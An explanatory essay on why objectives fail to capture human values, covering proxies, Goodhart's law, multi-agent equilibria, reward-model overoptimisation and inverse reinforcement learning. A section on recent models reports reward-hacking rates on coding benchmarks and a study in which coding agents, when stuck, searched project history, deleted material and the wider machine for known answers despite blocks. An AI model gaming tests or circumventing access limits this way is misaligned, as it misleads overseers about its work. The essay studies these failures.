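# Why it is hard to write one objective that captures human values, and harder to write many for many agents

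## Objectives, proxies and agents: the background

Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to give it an objective, meaning whatever they build, train or tell the system to pursue. This is easy for a chess program, because scoring a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0 captures everything that matters about winning at chess. Nobody knows how to write an equally complete objective for a system that drives a car or spends somebody's money. People care about a great many things in such settings, which the literature calls human values. Most of these values are unspoken and people disagree about them, so any stated objective captures only part of them.

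AI alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. The underlying model of AI is older and more settled than these definitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it the "standard model". People supply an objective, and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. Russell notes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that economists, statisticians and control engineers use the same model.

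### An assistant that buys shoes

Ana wants running shoes, and her only instruction to an AI shopping assistant is to buy the cheapest pair. She doesn't mention that she takes size 39, has a race on Saturday, and would hate to be stuck with shoes she can't return.

Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant is the agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In recent experiments, the agent is usually a language model (a system that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) with tools such as a web browser. The two terms come from economics, where the standard case is an employer who has to get an employee to act in the employer's interest. AI researchers use "agent" more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that the word doesn't imply acting for somebody else, and that even a thermostat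 counts as an agent.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that a person prefers. This one fits Ana:

| Outcome | Price | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right size, arrives Thursday | €80 | 10 |
| Right size, arrives in three weeks | €55 | 4 |
| No shoes | €0 | 0 |
| Wrong size, no returns | €15 | −2 |

Ana can also use these numbers to choose under risk. A 70% chance of the first outcome and a 30% chance of the second has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so she should prefer that gamble to a certain outcome with a utility of 8. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Ana's preferences meet the conditions, she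 has such a function, but finding it would mean asking her to compare gambles over every outcome that might matter to her, and there are far too many.

The instruction uses price instead. Price is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that only partly matches what Ana wants. It does track something she cares about, since she would take the cheaper of two pairs in her size that both arrive on Thursday. But ranking the three purchases in the table by price reverses her own ranking. Optimisation means searching for the option that scores highest on the objective, so an assistant that optimises for low price orders the €15 pair. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that the people who set that objective did not want.

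A current language model would probably ask for Ana's size before buying anything, because its developers had already trained it on a much broader objective than "buy the cheapest pair". They had to find a way to specify that broader objective too.

### Where objectives come from

The oldest method is to write a reward by hand. A reward is a number the system receives for what it does, and in reinforcement learning the system tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a company's software and is rewarded for the number of unit tests its code passes. A unit test is a short automatic check on one piece of a program. The rule is exact and easy to apply, but the tests are only a proxy for working software. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz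 and Shashua, 2026) describes the obvious failure, in which sophisticated code passes every supplied test and gets excellent benchmark results but contains a bug on an input nobody tried.

No formula exists for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn a score from people's judgements. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) explains the procedure to a US Senate subcommittee. Thousands of people rank possible answers from the model for accuracy, politeness and similar qualities. Developers use these rankings to derive a quality score that also applies to new answers, commonly by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They then train the language model further to favour answers that score high. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

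The learned score measures what the reviewers approved of, so it is another proxy, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses. In one experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Developers also set out in ordinary language how a model should behave. Such a document is a specification, a word that covers any act or result of stating an objective. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of about 23,000 words in January 2026 and calls it a constitution; OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Developers then need a way to turn the text into a training signal. In the method that Russell describes in a footnote to the testimony, the model itself ranks and criticises its possible outputs against principles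 in English, with no guarantee that its rankings are comparable to human ones. Prose can cover far more than a formula, but it is more ambiguous. McKinlay and colleagues observe that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, so developers have to interpret them for each application and may interpret them differently. A developer who writes that a model should be honest, harmless and helpful still has to say what would count as a failure of each.

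In practice one system often gets its objective from all three sources, with a user's instruction on top. Marklund and colleagues treat them alike in their mathematics. They write r\* for the designer's true reward, a function that scores outcomes, and r̂ for the proxy reward that the agent maximises. Whatever r̂ reflects of r\* has to arrive through some message from the designer, be it code, a set of rankings or a document. If the message has a fixed length of k bits, then

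I(r\*; r̂) ≤ k,

where the left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A choice between two preselected answers supplies at most one bit, so a million such choices supply at most a million, however large the network that developers fit to them. The bound does not by itself make a million bits too few. A language model has also read an enormous amount of human writing, and anything its objective absorbs from there about what people want would have to count as part of the message.

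The gap between what people really want from a system and the proxy it learns from varies by domain. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the alignment problem as this gap, and their main example is driving. The true objective is "drive safely and comfortably". A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, scoring a model by the probability it gave to what the driver did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hazard appears once in 10,000 moments of driving and human drivers always steer around it. A model that gives even odds to steering around the hazard and hitting it receives a penalty of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) each time, which averages 0.00007 per moment. A second model handles the hazard perfectly but is slightly worse at predicting where in a wide lane a driver will sit, which adds 0.001 per moment to its penalty. The first model scores better on the proxy because its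 penalty is about fourteen times smaller.

Mathematics is an exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides whether the system has succeeded, the criterion for success is the same as the desired result.

### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned one

The question of whether the stated objective is right is easy to confuse with the question of whether the trained system pursues it. Ana's assistant does exactly what it was instructed to do, so its failure lies in the stated objective.

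The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the second kind of failure with an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was in the same place in every training level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned something closer to "go there" than to the intended "get the coin". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds the case of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also picked up a second goal, collecting keys. A wrong objective is usually called goal misspecification, and a wrongly learned one is called goal misgeneralisation.

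The line between the two failures is not always clear. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the training data as part of the proxy, along with the scoring rule. By that definition, training levels in which the coin never moves are themselves a faulty statement of what the researchers wanted. With language models, it can also be hard to tell which failure has occurred without knowing what the model is pursuing, and Russell told the Senate in 2023 that there was no way to find out. The distinction still matters because better training methods could fix the coin agent but would not help Ana. It would still be difficult to put human values into an objective even if every system pursued exactly the objective it was given.

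### Wiener's factory and King Midas

People worried about giving machines the wrong objective before nearly all of this technology existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener was concerned about machines that act too fast for anyone to correct them in time. He wrote that people using such machines need to know beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

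Wiener had already seen programs learn to beat their programmers at checkers, and he applied the point to learning machines as well. Suppose a military trains a learning machine on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants. The machine may then find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival.

Russell's version uses King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. In the testimony, Russell uses "the King Midas problem" to mean "AI systems pursuing fixed objectives that are misspecified", and gives social media as an early example. Recommender systems maximise clicks or engagement and, Russell argues, learn to manipulate users to do so. This argument rested on theory and simulation. Russell acknowledged that nobody had been able to run the large-scale experiments that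 would test it, and blamed the platforms' secrecy. Some years earlier, in an interview with Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell had concluded from the Midas story that a machine should treat a request as evidence of what a person wants, and check before it acts.

### When there is more than one agent

Midas had to get one wish right, but when several agents act in the same world, the result for each principal depends on what the other agents do. Game theory describes such situations and defines a game as a decision situation with two or more agents.

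Suppose a shop releases a limited run of shoes online. Ana's assistant and the assistant of another buyer, Ben, can each queue normally or flood the site with thousands of requests. If both queue, both buyers do fairly well. If only one floods, its buyer gets the best pair at the best price and the other buyer gets nothing. If both flood, the site stalls and both buyers get a poor, late order. In each cell below, Ana's utility comes first and Ben's second.

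| | Ben's assistant queues | Ben's assistant floods |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant queues | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's assistant floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana's assistant does better by flooding whatever Ben's does. If Ben's queues, Ana gets 5 instead of 3, and if Ben's floods, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Ben's assistant, so both flood and each buyer gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If both queued, each buyer would get 3, but this is not an equilibrium because either assistant could get its buyer 5 by flooding. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. Other games have several equilibria, or only ones in which agents choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

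Welfare is a single measure of how well all the principals fare, and the usual simple choice is the average of their utilities. The average is 3 when both assistants queue, 2.5 when one floods and 1 at the equilibrium. Averaging assumes that Ana's utilities and Ben's are on a common scale. Multiplying all of Ana's by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but reverses the ranking, because the average becomes 25 when only her assistant floods and 16.5 when both queue. Russell lists comparing preferences between people among the open research problems. Finding the equilibrium requires no such comparison, because each agent considers only its own numbers. Both buyers are worse off there than if both assistants had queued.

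### Where error enters

With a single system, the path from people to results has two links:

what people want → one objective → behaviour

The first link fails when the objective omits something, as Ana's instruction omitted her size, or measures the wrong thing, as reviewers' approval does when an answer is persuasive but false. At the second link, training may instil a different goal from the stated one, as in the coin example. Even when training instils the stated goal, any error in that goal remains, and optimising for it can turn a small omission into a bad purchase.

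With several systems the path becomes:

what people want → many objectives → joint behaviour

With several agents, each objective at the first link can have the same faults as a single agent's objective. Someone may also have to divide a shared goal among the agents, or the agents may serve people who want incompatible things. The last link now includes the agents' effects on one another. In the shoe release, both assistants had their buyers' utilities exactly right and pursued them without error, so inspecting either assistant alone would not have revealed a problem.

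## What an optimiser does with the values an objective leaves out

Ana's instruction did not mention her shoe size, and she got shoes that did not fit. When an objective leaves out something people care about, that thing tends to come out worse than average, even though nothing in the objective pushes it up or down. This happens because the things people care about compete for the same money, time and attention. An optimiser that gets credit for only some of them can raise its score by taking resources from the rest.

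### Ten hours and two values

Suppose a tutor has ten hours to divide between exam practice, x, and creative problem-solving, y. The parents' true value is √x + √y. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first hour of either activity adds 1 and the tenth adds 0.16. The proxy counts only exam practice.

| Exam practice (x, also the proxy) | Problem-solving (y) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|
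| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Between 2 and 5 hours the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone who compared them over that range would conclude that the proxy works. Beyond 5 hours the true value falls, slowly at first (by 0.23 over the next three hours) and then faster (by 1.08 over the last two), because the first hours of any activity are worth the most. The proxy rises by one point an hour throughout, so the fall can't be detected from the proxy alone.

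### Why the omitted values fall to their minimum

The result does not depend on square roots. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The principal's utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function C. A state is feasible only if C is at most zero. In the tutor's case, C is x + y − 10. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, called its floor. The principal cannot list every attribute, so writes a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

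Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly and spend the shared resource this frees on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state was not final. This argument doesn't depend on how much the principal cares about the omitted attribute, so even a value that matters a thousand times more than exam practice would go to its floor.

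True utility may still be tolerable when an omitted attribute reaches its floor, as it is for the parents, who still have a true value of 3.16 when problem-solving drops to zero. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it counts, full optimisation is guaranteed to push true utility down to any chosen u or below once the floor on any one omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

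Lowering the floor on y can make the outcome much worse even when the proxy stays the same. Suppose y is a bank balance that can go into debt, the limit is still x + y = 10, and the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The value is about −0.01 at x = y = 5 and −1 at x = 10. If the bank allows a debt of 5, the agent goes on to x = 15 and the value drops to −148. If the bank allows a debt of 10, the value drops to about −22,000.

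Both theorems rest on assumptions that can fail. If the parents' true value were simply x + y, the two activities would be perfect substitutes, and moving all ten hours to exam practice would lose no value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that unlimited loss follows when the utility added by each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute falls towards zero and some technical conditions hold. That fits most of what people want, since few would give up all their sleep for more money. The other assumption is that every attribute uses up something the agent could spend elsewhere. Ana's assistant has no reason to pick an ugly colour unless ugly colours are cheaper. In a shop they often are, and this competition for resources links many values that seem unrelated.

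Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers put only the first two in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. Optimising the proxy can raise true utility to 20, with all four at 5, but true utility ends at about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. In their simulation, utility ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

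### Limiting impact, updating the objective, or stopping early

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably written proxy is then also a gain in true utility. This helps only if the agent has unused resources. A tutor who already works 10 hours cannot add exam practice without cutting problem-solving. A tutor who spends 2 hours on exam practice and 5 on problem-solving, with 3 free, can raise the true value from 3.65 to 4.47 by spending the free hours on exam practice. Leaving the omitted attributes alone is harder to ensure than spare resources, because there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them for the agent. Researchers have tried penalising any change to the world, but a useful agent has to change something.

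The second remedy is to keep rewriting the objective. At regular intervals the principal checks the state of the world and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch such an agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that takes from omitted attributes only what it can use for the proxy. The principal then names the J attributes for which one more unit of resource currently adds the most utility. In the tutor's case, at x = 2, exam practice adds value at a rate of 0.35 per extra hour and problem-solving at 0.18, so the parents should ask for exam practice. At x = 5 the two rates are equal and the parents should stop.

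Small steps of this kind reliably improve matters as long as the agent moves slowly compared with the principal's updates and does not interfere with them. Combining the two remedies works better still, and the process converges on the best feasible state if each round's proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest current rates and the agent holds all others fixed. But the principal then has to know which attribute matters most at the margin, which is demanding because the model assumes the principal could not write all the attributes down.

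A cruder method is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount averts this and produces something valuable. The danger in their model comes from competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to do so. The tutor's parents could likewise do well by stopping the optimiser at x = 5, but they would have to know where the true value peaks, which they cannot learn from the proxy.

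### Goodhart's law

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people conflate under this name.

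In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. Suppose a shoe's rating is the sum of its quality and the luck of who reviewed it, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A pair rated four points above average will then, on average, be only two points better than the average pair. The highest-rated pair is still the best choice given the ratings. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it only makes the result less good than the score implied.

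The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings fails in the worst storms. The tutor's proxy is mostly an example of this variant, since more exam practice went with better teaching only up to five hours.

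Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, a teacher can raise the recorded grades without any pupil learning more. The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

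Optimising a proxy too far can be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. If enormous gaps are very rare, a very high score still mostly indicates something good. If the distribution has a long tail, the highest scores tend to come from the largest gaps, and further optimisation can make things worse.

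### Proxies that nobody can hack

Some proxies might be safe however hard an agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues define this precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

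"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value. One that gives 1 for every room works if the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. It fails if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy, 2 to 1, but are worth less to the owner, 2.5 to 3.

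This safety depends on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms. If the robot can randomise, the safe proxy from the first example becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9, but is worth more to the owner, at 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true reward's ranking.

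Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, because one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would ever find that pair. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its dishwashing reward would not increase if it did. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this test, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, but fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than that policy did. The tutor's proxy is hackable by this test too if the tutor normally spends about two hours on exam practice, since full optimisation lowers the true value from 4.24 to 3.16.

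A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, and how often it does has to be measured. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

### Overoptimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. These measurements are now mostly of historical interest, though later work still builds on them. Gao and his colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model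 against these smaller proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised system's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the effect of stopping early. The fall also rules out the mildest explanation, because normally distributed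 random error alone would slow the gains without ever reversing them.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, and found that it fitted the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning.

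Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

When K is larger than log M, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation only adds a risk of overshooting. Doubling the gain through data alone means multiplying log M by four, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The 2022 study also used a model in place of people, so the "true" reward in both studies is much more consistent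 than the judgments of any real group of reviewers.

### How often recent models hack their rewards

By 2026 the more pressing cases involve agents that write code and use tools, where the reward is often a test suite or a measured speed. How often agents exploit these rewards varies greatly between benchmarks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models take illegitimate shortcuts in tasks they carry out with tools. Rates ranged from 0% for two of Anthropic's 2025 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to make a task easier by changing its constraints, especially on the harder versions. *SpecBench* (2026) follows coding agents over many steps and compares the score they optimise with their real performance. It found hacking in 78.5% of cases on Kernel-Bench, where models write fast low-level code for graphics chips, and in 44.1% on ALE-Bench, a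 set of hard optimisation problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | *SpecBench*, Kernel-Bench tasks | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *SpecBench*, Kernel-Bench tasks | 84.0% |

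Claude Opus 4.5 has both the lowest and the highest rate in this table, so a model's hacking rate means little unless the task is named. The two benchmarks count different things as hacks, which explains some of the difference, but the tasks probably explain more. Opus completed 88.5% of the tasks in the first benchmark, and an agent has nothing left to gain once a task is done. An agent that is trying to make code faster can always look for a higher score, and the gap between measured and real performance on *SpecBench* widened as agents got more steps. Frequency is also a poor guide to severity, because GPT-5.1-Codex hacked least often on Kernel-Bench but had the largest average gap. At one setting, a countermeasure called retrospection lowered the Kernel-Bench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate to 64.8%.

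In a later study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Each task asked for a fix or addition that the project's own programmers had already made, so a finished answer existed. To try to stop the models from looking it up, Gui blocked the network and removed later versions of the code from the project's history. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. The models typically began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched for later versions of the project, then for deleted material, and finally searched the rest of the machine.

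Gui used a lenient definition of cheating, which excluded cases where a model remembered the fix from its training or came across it while routinely browsing the history. But Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, and attempts were rare on easy ones, so the study does not show how often models cheat in everyday programming. Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut during training, in environments where the answer was available. That fits the pattern of the searches but remains an inference, since Gui did not observe the training. If Gui is right, the cause was an ordinary omission in the reward, which depended on whether the code passed the tests but not on where the code came from.

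### Why people manage with incomplete instructions

People often give each other incomplete instructions, and usually nothing terrible happens. If Ana had sent a friend to buy the cheapest running shoes, the friend would have asked for her size, or at least not have bought the wrong one. This is a serious objection to the idea that an incomplete objective must lead to disaster.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics of contracts to explain why rewards are misspecified. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and economists accepted long ago that nobody can write one. People fail to foresee some situations, and others would take too much effort to think through. Courts cannot verify everything, and sometimes the parties prefer to leave a point open and renegotiate when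 they know more. Reward designers face close counterparts of all these problems, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts work despite their omissions because law, custom and conscience fill the gaps, and both sides can count on this when they sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. The mover knows that the contract implicitly forbids breaking things and that a court would enforce this. The employer might also deduct the damage, fire the mover or warn others. Even if nobody noticed, most people would feel guilty about breaking the vase.

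Even so, people go wrong in much the same way as machines when the reward for one measurable thing is strong enough. In the contracts literature, the counterpart to the tutor is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends too little time on creative problem-solving. Another example is a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which leads them to talk customers into repairs they do not need. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that it can be better to pay the teacher a fixed salary, because a teacher with less incentive to raise test scores is less likely to neglect work that is hard to measure. For an AI system, this would mean deliberately rewarding the measurable task less than one could.

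The box-moving robot is also a dated example, because language models have learned from text that people don't want their vases broken. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that nobody can list human values in full, but argues that language models learn the unspoken ones from human writing and can therefore supply the terms an objective leaves out. Everyday experience largely supports this, since current assistants do ask for a shoe size when the user hasn't given one.

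An agent can know an implied term without acting on it. The human mover knows the term and has a reason to follow it, because he answers to a boss, a court and his conscience. Gui's coding models had surely read enough about programming to tell solving a problem from looking up the answer, but they searched for the answers anyway. Presumably, training had rewarded them for passing tests, and no penalty for searching had outweighed that reward. Heylighen also thinks the real challenge is getting models to apply the values they have learned.

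A developer could not simply write the missing terms in, either. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, the mover should ignore the vase. If the vase is sacred to those same patients, the answer may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading an AI system with one community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that the system will need some way to learn from local people which norms apply, as a newcomer to a country does.

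## Why values cannot simply be read off from people's choices

Even if nobody can write people's values down, an AI system might learn them from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, attempts this by using a record of someone's behaviour to infer the reward that person seems to be pursuing. RLHF, a closely related method, infers a reward from reviewers' choices between answers. Both methods need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. When the choices come from many people who want different things, a developer also needs a rule for combining them, and may adopt one without noticing.

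### One slice of cake, four explanations

A waiter offers Ana, who is on a diet, an apple or a slice of cake, and she takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any such behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns that reward into action, including all of a person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then

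π = p(R).

An observer who knows π still has to work out both p and R. At least four pairs explain the cake:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake, apple | What an assistant pursuing that reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1, 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent | Takes the cake whatever the reward | 0, 0 | Either |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1, 0 | Apple |
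| Weak-willed | Aims for the highest reward but gives in to sweet things | 0, 1 | Apple |

Ana's friends would probably give the last explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three degenerate, because anyone who knows a person's policy can construct them mechanically. The fully rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that Ana has never made a mistake. The anti-rational pair negates that reward, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The indifferent pair stores the whole policy in a planner that ignores the reward.

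Watching Ana for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no choice, so the observer doesn't need to get the scale right, and uncertainty that comes from seeing somebody in too few settings shrinks as the observer sees more. Uncertainty about the planner remains however much the observer sees, and it can lead to high regret, which is the shortfall between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible.

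### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that preferring short programs is not enough to let an observer infer people's values from their choices.

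Running the planner on the reward produces the policy π, so adding about one line to a program for any fitting pair turns it into a program for π. No fitting pair can be much shorter, then, than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum because each is the program for π plus a few lines. As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for Ana's behaviour takes a million bits. The indifferent pair might then take 1,000,050 bits, and the weak-willed pair would have to be about that short to compete.

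Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible pair will take longer to describe than the degenerate pairs, though they can only argue for this and not prove it. A description of the sensible pair must include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the description would need to include how much of each price was due to bias. The degenerate pairs need no such figures, because the fully rational and indifferent pairs treat none of a person's choices as mistakes and the anti-rational pair treats all of them as mistakes. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and within them, so somebody has to add those judgements to the record of behaviour.

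This is the weakest step in the argument. A sensible pair does contain more information than the policy, but so does every other pair, and a program that yields more information need not be longer. If a human brain contains something like goals and a flawed process for pursuing them, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could assume an empty universe at the start and write a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. By the same reasoning, this theory is close to the minimum length, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity because of it.

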